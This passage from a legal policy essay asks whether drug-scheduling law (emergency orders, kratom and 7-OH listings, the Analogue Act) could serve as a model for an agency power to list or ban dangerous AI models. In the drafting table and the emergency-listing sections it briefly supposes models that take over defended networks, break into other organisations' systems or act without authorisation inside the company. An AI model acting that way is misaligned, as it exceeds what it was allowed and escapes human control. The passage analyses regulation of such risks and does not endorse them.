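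If they did adopt Bumatay's view, the CSA would be easier to defend than the land law, because Congress itself wrote the drug crimes and their penalties, and the DEA only adds to the list of substances. An AI statute should follow that pattern. It should name the forbidden acts, such as training, possessing or releasing a listed system, and let the agency decide which systems to list.

The law professor Farber (2026), in *Gorsuch is (Partly) Right*, shares Gorsuch's worry that broad powers over emergencies and national security invite abuse, but rejects his remedy. A power to list AI systems would probably rest on both emergency and national security grounds.

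### Who decides what "superintelligent" means

A statute can satisfy the nondelegation doctrine and still not give an agency the power it claims. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that the EPA could not make power companies shift from coal to cleaner sources, because Congress had not clearly authorised a change of that importance. This rule, called the major questions doctrine, requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political significance.

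Mark and Scher have no doubt that a general scheme for approving AI models would qualify, because private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They find no existing agency with the necessary power. President Biden based part of his 2023 order on AI on the Defense Production Act, but they read that statute as a way to secure supplies the military needs and think it is a weak basis for restricting models. A new law would have to state the agency's powers explicitly. If Congress told an agency only to "identify" superintelligent systems, a court might well hold that the agency could publish a list but not ban anything on it.

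Under *Loper Bright*, if Congress used "superintelligent" without defining it, judges would decide what the word meant. They could consider the agency's view, but Mark and Scher note that its weight would depend on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it was. Consistency would be difficult for an agency that has to revise its definition every year as AI improves. Congress can largely avoid this problem by expressly authorizing the agency to define the term within stated limits, which *Loper Bright* permits. If those limits are too loose, though, the law is again open to the nondelegation objection.

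Other recent decisions affect the agency's independence and enforcement powers. *Summer 2026 Update*, a casebook supplement (Hickman, Pierce and Walker 2026), reports that the Court has overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that let Congress protect members of independent commissions from dismissal. This makes it harder to shield the head of an AI testing body from a president who dislikes its findings. *Modern Administrative Law, 2026 Supplement* (May and Myers 2026) reports that the Court has also extended the right to a jury trial to some penalties that agencies used to impose through their own judges. An AI agency that wanted to fine a developer might therefore have to sue in an ordinary court.

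### Free speech claims over code and weights

An AI developer could try to argue that a listed system is a form of speech, which the Toubys could not argue about Euphoria. The strength of the claim depends on which part of the system the agency lists. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write, read and discuss them. They rely on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case in which a federal trial court treated the source code of an encryption program as speech.

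They think weights are probably unprotected as speech because people don't discuss a model number by number, and because weights control what a machine does, much like the machine-readable form of a program, to which *Bernstein* did not extend protection. Text that a model produces is different because, although the model has no rights, its users and their readers do. The Supreme Court has not ruled on these questions. Under present law, a list of specific weights looks like the safest choice.

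Courts have repeatedly allowed limits on software because of what it does. Mark and Scher cite cases about exporting nuclear reactor simulations, selling programs that give stock advice and sharing files for making untraceable guns. A developer could reply that a language model's function is to produce language, so the government can't restrict what the model does without restricting what people say with it. But a rule that doesn't depend on the content of speech needs only to be substantially related to an important government interest, and a listing based on hacking ability would probably meet that standard.

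A listing based on a model's answers about biological weapons is legally riskier, because a court could decide that it targets content. The government would then need a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. Mark and Scher believe the government could still win, and cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups involved were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher don't mention that the crime also depended on an official list, which makes the precedent a better fit for AI listing.

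Mark and Scher mainly defend a licensing system, and their defence is weaker for an outright ban. A licensing system can lawfully restrict protected speech if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and if the government must justify each refusal. They warn that a flat prohibition comes close to a classic prior restraint, an order that stops speech in advance. Courts allow those only to prevent harm that is "direct, immediate, and irreparable".

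A Schedule I listing is much closer to a prohibition than to a licence. A temporary order would also delay court review. *Touby* allowed that delay for a drug, but a court might not allow it for something it regarded as speech. Congress could reduce this risk by letting a developer challenge a temporary AI order in court within days. Congress should also keep research papers off the list. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material.

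### The developer who has already spent the money

If a company lawfully trained a model at great expense and the agency listed it the following month, the company could claim that the government had taken its property without due process, which normally means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. Mark and Scher doubt that a developer has a protected interest in a model it has not yet built. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Court held that a professor on a one-year contract had no property interest in being rehired, because he had only hoped for renewal. Mark and Scher still expect developers to claim that early spending created an entitlement, and they advise Congress to specify when an entitlement begins and to let licences expire.

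This advice suits a licensing law, but under the CSA's approach, the developer of an unlisted model already owns something of value when the agency issues its order. The developer therefore has a stronger claim to a hearing than Mark and Scher's analysis implies, and the ordinary scheduling procedure would satisfy that claim. In an emergency, the government can sometimes act first, as when officials seize diseased food, but it should offer a hearing soon afterwards.

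Even after a fair hearing, the company might not get its money back. Courts uphold economic regulation if they can think of a legitimate reason for it, and Mark and Scher find no constitutional right to innovate. They leave open whether a developer would be owed compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The developer's claim would probably be strongest if the government ordered it to destroy the weights. The Constitution also forbids punishing people for acts that were legal when they did them, so a listing could make it a crime to keep the model but not to have trained it. The statute would need a grace period for owners to delete, surrender or register a listed model.

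A developer might also complain of unequal treatment. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from one homeowner in exchange for a water connection and only 15 feet from her neighbours. The Supreme Court allowed her to sue as a "class of one". Anthropic could have made a similar argument about Commerce's June order restricting Fable 5. Mark and Scher think such claims would rarely succeed against an agency that documents its reasons.

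### A drafting test

The following phrases are illustrations, and the predictions assume that courts keep the present tests.

| Wording in an AI listing power | Would it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "No person may train, possess or release a listed system" | Very probably | Congress defines the crime and clearly authorises the ban |
| "A system that can take over a defended network without human help, in tests under this section" | Very probably | A court can check the finding |
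| "No accepted method exists for keeping the system under human control" | Probably | It resembles the CSA's safety finding, though "accepted" needs a definition |
| "The agency shall update its tests as technology advances, using these criteria" | Probably | The Court upheld an "evolving" definition with fixed criteria |
| "A system that poses an unacceptable risk to society" | Doubtful | Older cases accepted phrases as loose as this, but not for a power to ban much of an industry |
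| "Superintelligence, as the Secretary may define it" | Probably not | Congress sets no boundary |
| "Any system that a designated laboratory certifies as dangerous" | No, if the laboratory is private | No official makes the decision |
| "A system that spreads dangerous ideas" | No | It targets the content of speech |
| "No court may review a listing in any proceeding" | No | It removes the defence that *Touby* preserved |

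A court might uphold even the doubtful phrases if it read limits into them from the rest of the statute. Congress could also fix the constitutional problem with an open-ended definition by voting on each new version, as some bills provide, but it would lose the speed that makes delegation attractive.

The bill from Sanders and Casar largely avoids the delegation problem because it defines the banned systems itself. But courts would have difficulty applying its phrase "a broad range of domains or tasks". A judge could check a finding that a system had completed 45 of 50 tasks named in the law, but would have much less basis for deciding whether 50 tasks were a broad range.

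## Emergency listing before the evidence is complete

Speed is a large part of the case for letting an agency decide. The fastest route the DEA regularly uses is section 811(h) of the Controlled Substances Act, the temporary scheduling power the Supreme Court upheld in *Touby*. Between March and August 2026, the DEA used it on at least nine drugs.

### How section 811(h) works

The DEA can use this power only on a drug that is on no schedule and that the FDA has neither approved nor exempted for clinical trials. This exclusion protects an approved medicine but does not necessarily protect the substances the body makes from it. In August 2026 the DEA listed O-desmethyltramadol (O-DSMT), which the liver makes from the approved painkiller tramadol. According to the DEA's Federal Register notice, O-DSMT accounts for most of tramadol's opioid effect. Patients can still take tramadol, but anyone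 who makes or sells O-DSMT directly is handling a Schedule I drug.

To schedule a drug on an emergency basis, the DEA's Administrator must find an "imminent hazard to the public safety," which Congress did not define. The Administrator has to consider only three of the eight factors used in ordinary scheduling, two on the record of abuse and one on public health. The Administrator can leave out dependence and the state of scientific knowledge, which are probably among the slowest to study.

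HHS loses most of its influence in an emergency. The DEA must notify HHS and consider its comments, but HHS cannot veto a temporary order because Congress exempted such orders from section 811(b), which normally gives it that power. For the street sedative bromazolam, HHS replied within 14 days that it did not object, after the FDA checked for applications to sell the drug or test it on people and found none. That review was much narrower than the long evaluation of marijuana.

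The DEA then publishes its notice and waits at least 30 days. It maintains that it does not have to take public comments first (Malkin, 2026, *DEA targets synthetic kratom-related products mitragynine pseudoindoxyl, MGM-15, and MGM-16*).

An emergency order can place a drug only in Schedule I, the strictest American schedule. A United Nations commission voted in March 2024 to put bromazolam in the mildest of the four schedules of the 1971 drug treaty, but the DEA's emergency order in the Federal Register still had to put it in Schedule I. The DEA also wrote that section 811(h) does not require it to consider accepted medical use, although it did so anyway and found none. That reading is hard to reconcile with *Touby*, in which the Court counted the ordinary Schedule I findings among the limits on the emergency power.

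An emergency order lasts two years. The DEA can extend it by a year if it has begun the ordinary procedure, as it did for CUMYL-PEGACLONE, a synthetic cannabinoid it had listed in December 2023 (DEA, 2025). Congress doubled both periods in 2012.

### MDMA, 1984 to 1988

MDMA was one of the first drugs the DEA listed under this power. In July 1984 the agency had proposed putting it in Schedule I through the ordinary process, and psychiatrists who thought it useful in therapy asked for a hearing. While that hearing was under way, the DEA issued an emergency order that took effect on 1 July 1985. The agency cited open sales of the drug and research in which MDA, a close chemical relative, had damaged nerve cells in rats.

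Some of the resulting prosecutions failed because the Attorney General had delegated the ordinary scheduling power to the DEA, but not the newer emergency power. In *United States v. Spain* (1987), a federal appeals court reversed an MDMA conviction for this reason. The Attorney General then expressly delegated the emergency power. An AI company's lawyers would look for the same kind of mistake, so a statute should name the official who can sign an emergency order.

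In May 1986 the administrative law judge, Francis Young, found that MDMA had an accepted medical use and recommended Schedule III. The DEA rejected his advice and made the Schedule I listing permanent that November. Lester Grinspoon, a Harvard psychiatrist, sued and won the 1987 ruling that medical use does not depend on FDA approval. MDMA came off the schedules in December 1987. The DEA reconsidered and, on new reasoning, put it back in Schedule I in March 1988.

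The emergency order was therefore never fully tested on its merits. It kept MDMA illegal while the ordinary procedure ran, and it stopped therapists from using the drug, although their experience with it was the main evidence for a milder schedule. An emergency listing of an AI system could likewise stop the use that would provide evidence of its benefits.

### Kratom, 2016

People in Southeast Asia have long chewed kratom leaves or brewed them as tea. The leaf's two best-studied compounds are mitragynine and 7-hydroxymitragynine (7-OH), which both act on the same brain receptors as opioids. In August 2016 the DEA gave notice that it would put both in Schedule I. Because mitragynine is plentiful in the leaf, the order would in effect have banned kratom itself.

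Users protested, and many said kratom had helped them stop taking stronger opioids. More than 100,000 people signed a petition to the White House, and members of Congress objected. In October the DEA withdrew the notice after receiving numerous comments (Congressional Research Service, *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances*, 2026).

Public protest served as a check on the DEA in this case, as HHS or a court might have in an ordinary one. This was possible only because the DEA had to announce its plan before acting on it.

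### 7-OH, 2025 to 2026

The leaf contains little 7-OH, but manufacturers can make it from mitragynine, and they began selling it in concentrated tablets, gummies and drinks. In July 2025 HHS, relying on the FDA's work, recommended scheduling certain 7-OH products. The DEA issued two notices almost a year later, on 6 July 2026. One covered 7-OH above a threshold, and the other covered any amount of three related opioids, mitragynine pseudoindoxyl (MGPI), MGM-15 and MGM-16.

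NutraIngredients' *DEA moves to ban 7-OH, an emerging threat* (2026) reported that HHS had asked the public for evidence on what concentration of 7-OH might be an imminent hazard. HHS later extended the deadline for responses to 10 September. The three related compounds needed no concentration threshold, so the DEA listed them on 26 August and left 7-OH unlisted.

In October the DEA issued new notices and regrouped the four substances. *DEA Reevaluates Regulations on 7-OH and Other Kratom-Linked Opioids* (Diaz, 2026) explains that HHS had found evidence that MGPI might also occur in trace amounts in some kratom products. The DEA filed the resulting orders on 4 December.

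| Substance | Order of 26 August 2026 | Orders filed on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7-OH | Not listed | Schedule I above set thresholds, from 9 December |
| MGPI | Schedule I in any amount | Schedule I above the same thresholds, from 9 December |
| MGM-15 and MGM-16 | Schedule I in any amount | No change |

The December orders therefore add 7-OH, loosen the control on MGPI and leave the other two where they were. EconoTimes' *U.S. Schedules Dec. 9 Effective Date for Above-Threshold 7-OH and MGPI Controls* (2026) sets out the thresholds. A solid product is listed if it has more than 1 milligram of 7-OH and MGPI combined per gram, and a liquid if it has more than 1 milligram per millilitre. A product is also listed if it has less than 100 times as much mitragynine as 7-OH and MGPI combined. For example, a gram of powder with 50 milligrams of mitragynine and 0.6 milligrams of 7-OH is below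 the concentration limit, but its ratio is about 83 to 1, so it is in Schedule I. The ratio test makes it harder for a seller to add 7-OH and then avoid control by diluting the product.

In July the DEA had proposed a limit of 0.05% 7-OH for leaf. The December order doubled it to 0.1%, making the order less likely to restrict ordinary kratom.

The August order had a more serious defect. In the Federal Register, the DEA contrasted MGPI with compounds that occur naturally in the plant. If HHS's later evidence is right, some ordinary kratom contains MGPI, and therefore contained a Schedule I drug for the 105 days between the two orders. About 1.9 million Americans used kratom in 2022. In August, a trade group asked a federal judge to rule that the order did not cover compounds that occur naturally in the leaf, according to Law360's *Kratom Group Says DEA Order Could Snare Natural Wares*.

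*The DEA Is Cracking Down on Kratom* (Cara, 2026) reports that some advocates who had opposed the DEA supported the narrower version after years of protests and lawsuits. The 2016 notice had also included 7-OH. If the DEA had listed only that compound, with a threshold, it might have prevented much of the later trade. Instead it tried to ban the leaf as well, lost, and did not list 7-OH for another ten years.

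### How fast the emergency route is

The DEA moves quickly when measured from the published notice, but not when measured from the letter in which it first told HHS of its plans.

| Drug | First reports in the DEA's account | Letter to HHS | Notice | Order | Days from notice | Days from letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bromazolam | 2016 | 14 June 2024 | 15 December 2025 | 16 March 2026 | 91 | 640 |
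| O-DSMT | 2011 | 27 May 2025 | 24 June 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 49 | 442 |
| MGPI, MGM-15 and MGM-16 | 2024, for MGPI in shops | 15 December 2025 | 6 July 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 51 | 254 |

Four new opioids on DEA's list of 2026 actions went from notice to order in 57 days. The order for 7-OH came 156 days after its first notice, 56 days after its second, and more than 16 months after HHS's recommendation.

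Neither the waiting period nor HHS accounts for most of the delay. HHS answered all three letters in the table within 36 days. For bromazolam, another 535 days passed between HHS's first answer and the notice. During that time the two agencies exchanged letters again because the first exchange was out of date. The DEA's notices do not explain the gap. The administration changed during that period, and the DEA had to write up its evidence, but section 811(h) sets no deadline for acting on a known hazard.

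People kept taking the drugs in the meantime. Diaz reports that American poison centres were notified of 593 exposures to 7-OH in 2025 and 901 in the first half of 2026. By February 2026 the DEA's toxicology programme had detected bromazolam in 201 fatal overdoses. Most of those overdoses also involved fentanyl, so an earlier order would not have prevented all of those deaths.

An AI agency with the same power could be just as slow. At AISI's estimated doubling rate, the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete would grow by about 28% in 51 days but 22-fold in 640 days. Setting a deadline for the agency to act on a worrying test result would therefore help much more than shortening the notice period.

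### An imminent hazard inside a laboratory

The DEA could cite deaths for every drug in the table except MGM-16, which it had found no evidence of anyone selling to consumers. It relied instead on animal studies that put MGM-16's painkilling strength at about 240 times that of morphine, the drug's similarity to the other two, online posts by people who wanted it, and one seller's page listing it for upcoming sale. The agency wrote that leaving it out would create a loophole "that manufacturers are already poised to exploit".

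MGM-16 is the best drug precedent for listing an unreleased AI system. An agency could similarly base a listing on a model's test results and planned release date. But MGM-16 had two chemical relatives that had already turned up in fatal overdoses, whereas the first dangerous AI system might not resemble any system that has already caused harm.

How readily "imminent" fits an AI system depends on how the danger would get out of the laboratory.

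| Situation | Would the hazard be imminent? |
|---|---|
| A developer has set a date for publishing the weights of a model that can take over defended networks | Yes, this is close to the MGM-16 case |
| The same model is private, but intruders are inside the developer's network | Yes |
| A model used only inside the company has broken into other organisations' systems | Probably, if it could do so again and cause serious damage |
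| A model has alarming test results, but there is no release date, known intrusion or incident | Doubtful |
| A training run seems likely to produce such a model in six months | Probably not, on the ordinary meaning of the word |

A statute that borrowed the CSA's phrase would be worst at handling the last two situations, which are the ones that most worry supporters of a superintelligence ban. Congress could instead define a hazard as imminent if serious harm might become irreversible before the ordinary procedure could finish. The definition would have to assume a fixed length for that procedure, such as one year. Otherwise a slow agency would have wider emergency powers than a quick one, and if the procedure took as long as marijuana's four years, almost any risk would qualify.

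The definition should also make clear that uncertainty alone is not enough. DEA (2026) justified the July notices partly by describing the drugs' effects as "highly unpredictable", which could be true of almost any new frontier model. An agency should have to point to a measured ability and a plausible way for it to cause harm outside the laboratory. For a training run, the agency might accept results from a partly trained version of the model.

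The exclusion of approved drugs from emergency scheduling would not suit AI well, because an approved AI system may turn out to have new abilities, whereas a tested medicine does not gain new effects after the FDA approves it. If an AI law exempted approved systems from emergency orders, the approving agency would need its own power to suspend them immediately.

### What 30 days' notice would do

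For drugs, the notice period gives lawful businesses time to take the product off their shelves and critics time to object. Some sellers presumably use it to sell off stock, but each sale reduces what is left, and the police can seize the rest once the period ends.

The incentives are worse with an open-weight model. A public warning that the government will ban it in 30 days would give people a reason to download it immediately, and every download creates another copy. A developer that had not yet released the weights could legally publish them during the notice period. Customers of a hosted model could use its answers to train a substitute. Even if a system never leaves the laboratory, thieves could learn from the notice that its weights are worth stealing.

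An agency that acts without notice may miss relevant evidence. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic had not yet published its evidence that other models had the same ability. A comment period might have brought out that evidence before every customer lost access, as the 2016 notice brought out kratom users' objections.

A temporary freeze could keep much of the benefit of notice. The agency would forbid the developer to release, copy or transfer the weights on the day it gave notice, but existing customers could keep using a hosted version that testers considered safe enough. The developer and outside experts would then have 30 days to contest the evidence before a full listing took effect. Some AI bills include emergency powers to halt a system. If the weights were already published, a freeze would do little beyond requiring the large hosting sites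 to take them down.

Congress would also have to let the agency choose something milder than Schedule I. Officials know least about a system in an emergency, which is when the CSA gives them only the harshest option. An order against publishing the weights may be enough if officials fear theft or misuse by strangers. If they fear that the system itself will act without authorisation inside the company, the agency would need to stop it from running.

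### Whether two years is the right length

A temporary drug scheduling order lasts two years, which gives researchers time to study a compound that will not change in the meantime. If the DEA cannot finish permanent scheduling by then, the control lapses unless Congress extends it, as it did repeatedly for the fentanyl class.

Two years is too long to rely on one evaluation of an AI system. If AISI's trend continued, the hacking tasks that the best models can complete would become about 34 times longer during a two-year order. Open-weight models would probably have matched the listed system long before the order expired.

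The expiry of an order would not make an AI model less dangerous, though, because its weights would be just as capable as before. An expiry date would also give the developer a reason to delay the proceedings. The legal limit is also less strict than it appears. The August order on MGPI was due to end on 26 August 2028, but the December order runs until 9 December 2028, so the DEA will have controlled the drug for more than 27 months without using its one-year extension.

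Shorter orders with compulsory retesting would suit AI better. The agency could be required to repeat its evaluation every six months, using current tools, and publish whether the system still met the criteria and whether any unlisted systems now did too. The order would lapse only if the agency failed to renew it, and even then the ban on copying the weights could last until a court or the testing body had reviewed it. This would place a heavy burden on the testing body, but retesting is necessary when the agency acts before the evidence is complete.

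### False alarms and late action

An emergency power should tolerate some false alarms, and how many depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *p* be the probability that a system is dangerous, *L* the loss if officials leave a dangerous system alone, and *C* the loss if they list a harmless one. Assuming the order works, listing is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* being greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). Officials should therefore list a system when *p* is above 50% if the two losses are equal, but when it is above about 1% if leaving a dangerous system alone is 100 times worse.

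The formula shows why people who fear a catastrophe want a low standard of evidence, and how easily officials could abuse one. Whoever chooses *L* largely determines the result, and a large enough value would justify listing every new model. The formula also assumes that an order prevents the harm. If people have already copied the weights, an order would burden the developer and its customers while adding very little safety.

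The harm from a false alarm can be permanent. A Kansas City kratom company destroyed $10 million worth of products after the August order (Rivas, 2026, *Kansas City kratom company destroys $10 million in products after DEA crackdown*). Concentrated products would probably have remained illegal under the December thresholds, so destroying them may not have been a mistake. But the stock would have been gone even if the DEA had completely reversed its order. An AI agency can avoid most of that loss by sealing a model's weights under supervision during an emergency and ordering their destruction only after a full hearing.

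Mistakes also affect later decisions. The DEA's listing of the inactive compound benzylfentanyl in 1985 did little lasting harm, because few people wanted it and the order lapsed. A large, organised public opposed the kratom notice, and after the notice failed, kratom went a decade without federal scheduling. Popular AI models have far more users than kratom. An agency that listed one on weak evidence could lose the political support it would need for its next order, which might address a real danger.

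On balance, this favours a low threshold for a freeze on release and copying, which officials can easily reverse, and a considerably higher one for shutting down a system people already use. The CSA has a single emergency standard because it has a single emergency penalty. Under the same arrangement for AI, an official who thinks a system has a 5% chance of being catastrophic would have to either ban it or let its developer publish the weights.

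## Near-copies: the Analogue Act and derivative AI models

An emergency order names a specific model, so a developer could alter that model slightly and release the result as new. Drug makers were doing much the same in the 1980s, and Congress responded with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 (the Analogue Act). The Act lets prosecutors treat an unlisted drug as a Schedule I substance, without a new order, if it is close enough to a listed one.

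### What counts as an analogue

The Department of Justice dates designer drugs to the 1970s, when underground chemists began altering the molecules of controlled substances to keep their effects while escaping the CSA. Nobody checked the new drugs for safety. In the 1980s, a bad batch of MPPP, a relative of the painkiller meperidine, left several healthy people with permanent symptoms of advanced Parkinson's disease. *United States v. Forbes* (Babcock, 1992), a federal trial judge's ruling on the Analogue Act, cites a 1985 Senate Judiciary Committee report that police were one step behind the chemists.

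Section 802(32) defines a controlled substance analogue in three clauses:

1. Its chemical structure is substantially similar to that of a drug in Schedule I or II.
2. It has a stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect substantially similar to, or greater than, that of a drug in Schedule I or II.
3. A particular person claims or intends that it will have such an effect.

The definition of an analogue excludes drugs already scheduled or approved by the FDA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* (2025). Every analogue counts as a Schedule I substance, even if the drug it resembles is in Schedule II, so a near-copy of cocaine, a Schedule II drug, is controlled more strictly than cocaine itself.

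Section 813 adds that the law covers an analogue only to the extent that it is intended for human consumption. A factory can therefore buy an industrial chemical that resembles a drug if nobody intends to consume it. Some sellers have tried to avoid the law by printing "not for human consumption" on the packet. In 2018 Congress made clear that such a label does not settle the matter by itself (U.S. Code, *Treatment of controlled substance analogues*). Courts can also consider the price, whether the product works for its advertised purpose, and whether the seller should have known that customers would swallow or inhale it.

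The three clauses are joined by "or", which suggests that any one of them is enough. Babcock rejected that reading because it would count alcohol and caffeine as analogues, since both can affect the nervous system much as some listed drugs do. Powdered sugar would also become an analogue whenever a dealer passed it off as cocaine. The House version of the bill had an "and" after the first clause, and the final text dropped the word without explanation. Babcock concluded that an analogue must have a similar structure, and must also either have a similar effect or be claimed to have one.

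Most courts have agreed. *United States v. Roberts* (2004), an appeals court decision, cites rulings from two other appeals courts that read the definition the same way. The Supreme Court has assumed this reading without deciding whether it is right. But the Congressional Research Service still described structure and effect as alternatives in 2025.

### Forbes: a law too vague for one drug

Damon Forbes and his co-defendants faced charges for distributing alpha-ethyltryptamine (AET). The drug company Upjohn began selling AET as an antidepressant in 1960 and withdrew it several years later because of toxic side effects. Two chemical manufacturers still sold it to the public without restriction, and the defendants had allegedly bought theirs from one of them by mail.

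Prosecutors argued that AET was an analogue of DMT and DET, two hallucinogens in Schedule I. One DEA chemist testified that the structures were substantially similar because all three compounds belong to the tryptamine family. Another DEA chemist testified that they were not, because a nitrogen-containing part of the AET molecule has a different form. The first chemist conceded that reputable scientists disagree even about how to compare structures. In 1990 the same prosecutors' office had declined to charge Forbes over AET because of this dispute, and Forbes had obtained the paperwork.

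Constitutional due process requires a criminal law to give fair warning and to limit arbitrary enforcement. Babcock held that the Act did neither as applied to AET, and he dismissed the case. He noted that only the prosecutors and the chemist they chose had changed between 1990 and 1992.

The ruling has had little influence. Prelogar, Argentieri and Romano (2024) told the Supreme Court in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* that federal appeals courts had uniformly rejected vagueness challenges to the Act. The facts in *Forbes* were also unusually favourable to the defence, since AET began as a commercial medicine and nobody had designed it to evade the schedules. Babcock also relied partly on the fact that the Act did not require a defendant to know about the similarity, a requirement the Supreme Court has since supplied.

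### McFadden: what the seller must know

Stephen McFadden supplied "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine or methamphetamine, to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia. He sold them under names such as "Speed" and "The New Up" for $15 a gram, and the owner resold them for $30 to $70. He labelled some of the product as containing no listed drugs or analogues of them. A jury convicted him on nine counts after the judge told jurors, in effect, that they could convict him even if he did not know the powders were illegal or resembled a listed drug in structure.

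In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), which FindLaw publishes in full, the Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's judgment and told it to consider whether the faulty instruction had mattered. The justices held that prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. They can do this in two ways:

- They can show that he knew the substance was illegal under the CSA or the Analogue Act, even if he did not know what it was.
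- They can show that he knew the features that make it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act.

Evidence of either kind can be circumstantial, such as hiding the business from the police. Chief Justice Roberts disagreed with one part of the reasoning. The majority had written that someone who knows he is selling heroin is guilty even if he doesn't know that heroin is on a schedule. Roberts replied that this works badly for obscure drugs, and asked readers which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, is a controlled substance. (It is hydrocodone.)

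Knowing a drug's effect does not prove knowledge of its chemical structure, as Gorsuch (2015) explained in *United States v. Makkar* while still an appeals court judge. Two men who ran a convenience store in Oklahoma had sold incense with effects like marijuana's. The trial judge excluded evidence that they had offered to let state officers test the incense and to stop selling it until the results came back. He also told jurors that they could infer knowledge of the incense's structure from knowledge of its effect. Gorsuch called this a logical fallacy, since aspirin and Tylenol both relieve pain but most scientists put them in different chemical groups. The court vacated both men's convictions under the Act.

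### A verdict after the act

These cases limit who can be guilty, but a seller can't use them to determine in advance which drugs are analogues. A jury decides that at trial, separately in each case. In *United States v. Way*, the Ninth Circuit (2020) accepted that disagreement within the DEA about a compound was irrelevant, because the decision belonged to the jury.

The prosecution of Benjamin Galecki and Charles Ritchie shows how this can go wrong. Their company, Zencense, sold "spice", a smokable product containing the synthetic cannabinoid XLR-11. Prosecutors charged them, arguing that XLR-11 was an analogue of JWH-018, which was already in Schedule I. The two molecules share a central structure. But XLR-11 has a three-carbon ring where JWH-018 has a much larger double ring, and it has a fluorine atom in place of a hydrogen.

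The defendants' lawyers, Felman, Yanes and Breslow (2024), describe the scientific dispute in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. The prosecution's own expert agreed that "substantially similar" has no scientific definition and that chemists could reasonably reject his conclusion. A former DEA chemist testified that he had told the agency the two structures were substantially different. Prosecutors then urged the jurors to compare the molecules for themselves. The jury convicted the men, and each received a 20-year sentence. In Texas, another jury acquitted a retailer and its owners of every Analogue Act charge over the same company's XLR-11 products.

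Felman and colleagues add that the government does not publish a list of the drugs it considers analogues. They were writing as advocates, but the two verdicts support their central complaint, since a seller who had consulted a chemistry professor might well have received the wrong answer.

In *USA v. Galecki* (2023), the Ninth Circuit rejected the claim that the Analogue Act was too vague as applied to XLR-11. It held that one way to prove structural similarity is to show that two molecules share a significant core and that their remaining differences don't materially change the relevant characteristics. Felman and colleagues object that this lets a similar effect stand in for a similar structure. The objection has some force because the shared core here included a ring system found in many medicines.

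The government's best reply is that a precise boundary would help people evade the law. If the Act specified how many atoms a chemist had to change to make a drug legal, chemists would change that many. Zencense had switched from one cannabinoid to another as officials listed each in turn. It sold its spice as potpourri, at about 90 times the price of ordinary potpourri. Prelogar and colleagues quote an older Supreme Court case for the point that people who go "perilously close" to forbidden conduct take the risk of crossing the line. They add that many criminal laws depend on matters of degree, and that requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt protects defendants in close cases.

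This is a good answer to someone who keeps redesigning a product to stay off the schedules, but a much weaker one to someone like Forbes, who had official paperwork suggesting that his conduct was legal. Uncertainty also deters lawful activity. Society loses little if a maker of drugs sold as potpourri gives up, but it could lose a good deal if hospitals and universities stopped adapting AI models for fear of how a jury might rule.

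Congress could have given sellers better notice while keeping some flexibility. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stop the Importation and Trafficking of Synthetic Analogues Act of 2017* would have created a sixth schedule, Schedule A, where sellers could have looked up synthetic analogues. Prosecutors also have reasons to want a list. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Justice Department finds analogue cases burdensome because each involves complex chemistry, which is partly why Congress has listed fentanyl-related substances as a class.

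### Five AI models

Suppose officials list model A because it took over a defended test network, using specified tools and less than $1,000 of computing. Four other models could plausibly count as near-copies.

- **B** is fine-tuned from A's weights, which usually costs far less than training a model from nothing.
- **C** is distilled from A's answers to a large number of questions. Its maker doesn't need A's weights, and C may have a different size and design.
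- **D** comes from a company that trained it independently. It matches A's score on the network test.
- **E** is a weaker model that fails the test with the specified tools but matches A once someone connects it to better ones.

Under a lineage test, which corresponds to chemical structure, the law would cover any model built from a listed model's weights or outputs. Under a capability test, which corresponds to effect, it would cover any model that does as well as A on the evaluation that led to A's listing. A statute could also require both, as most courts read the Analogue Act to do. Because further training can add or remove abilities, the table includes a dangerous and a harmless version of both B and C.

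| Model | Lineage test | Capability test | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, still able to take over the network | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| B, retrained to translate contracts and no longer able to hack | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| C, which has learned A's hacking skill | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| C, a small model that only answers customers' emails | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
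| D, equally dangerous | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| E, with the better tools | Not covered | Covered only if testers supply those tools | Not covered |

The lineage test misses two dangerous systems, D and E, and restricts two harmless ones. It is also harder to apply to C than to B. Fine-tuning often leaves most of a model's weights close to their original values, so an inspector with both files has a good chance of recognising B as a derivative of A. C's weights may not resemble A's at all, so evidence of its lineage would be in its maker's training records or in the logs of whoever hosted A.

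A rule based on lineage can also cover far too many models. Once A has been in public use for a year, its answers are all over the internet, so a company that trains D on web pages might include a little of A's output without intending to. A usable rule would need a minimum requirement, such as a set share of the training data coming from A or a deliberate effort to imitate it.

The capability test gives the best results in the table, but only if testers choose the right task and tools. D might match A on general tests of mathematics and programming and still be unable to break into anything. Assuming that D can hack because of those scores would repeat the mistake Gorsuch found in the Oklahoma case, of inferring one shared trait from another. With E, testers must decide when to stop adding tools. If a toolkit does nearly all the hacking itself, even a harmless model would pass the test when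 connected to it.

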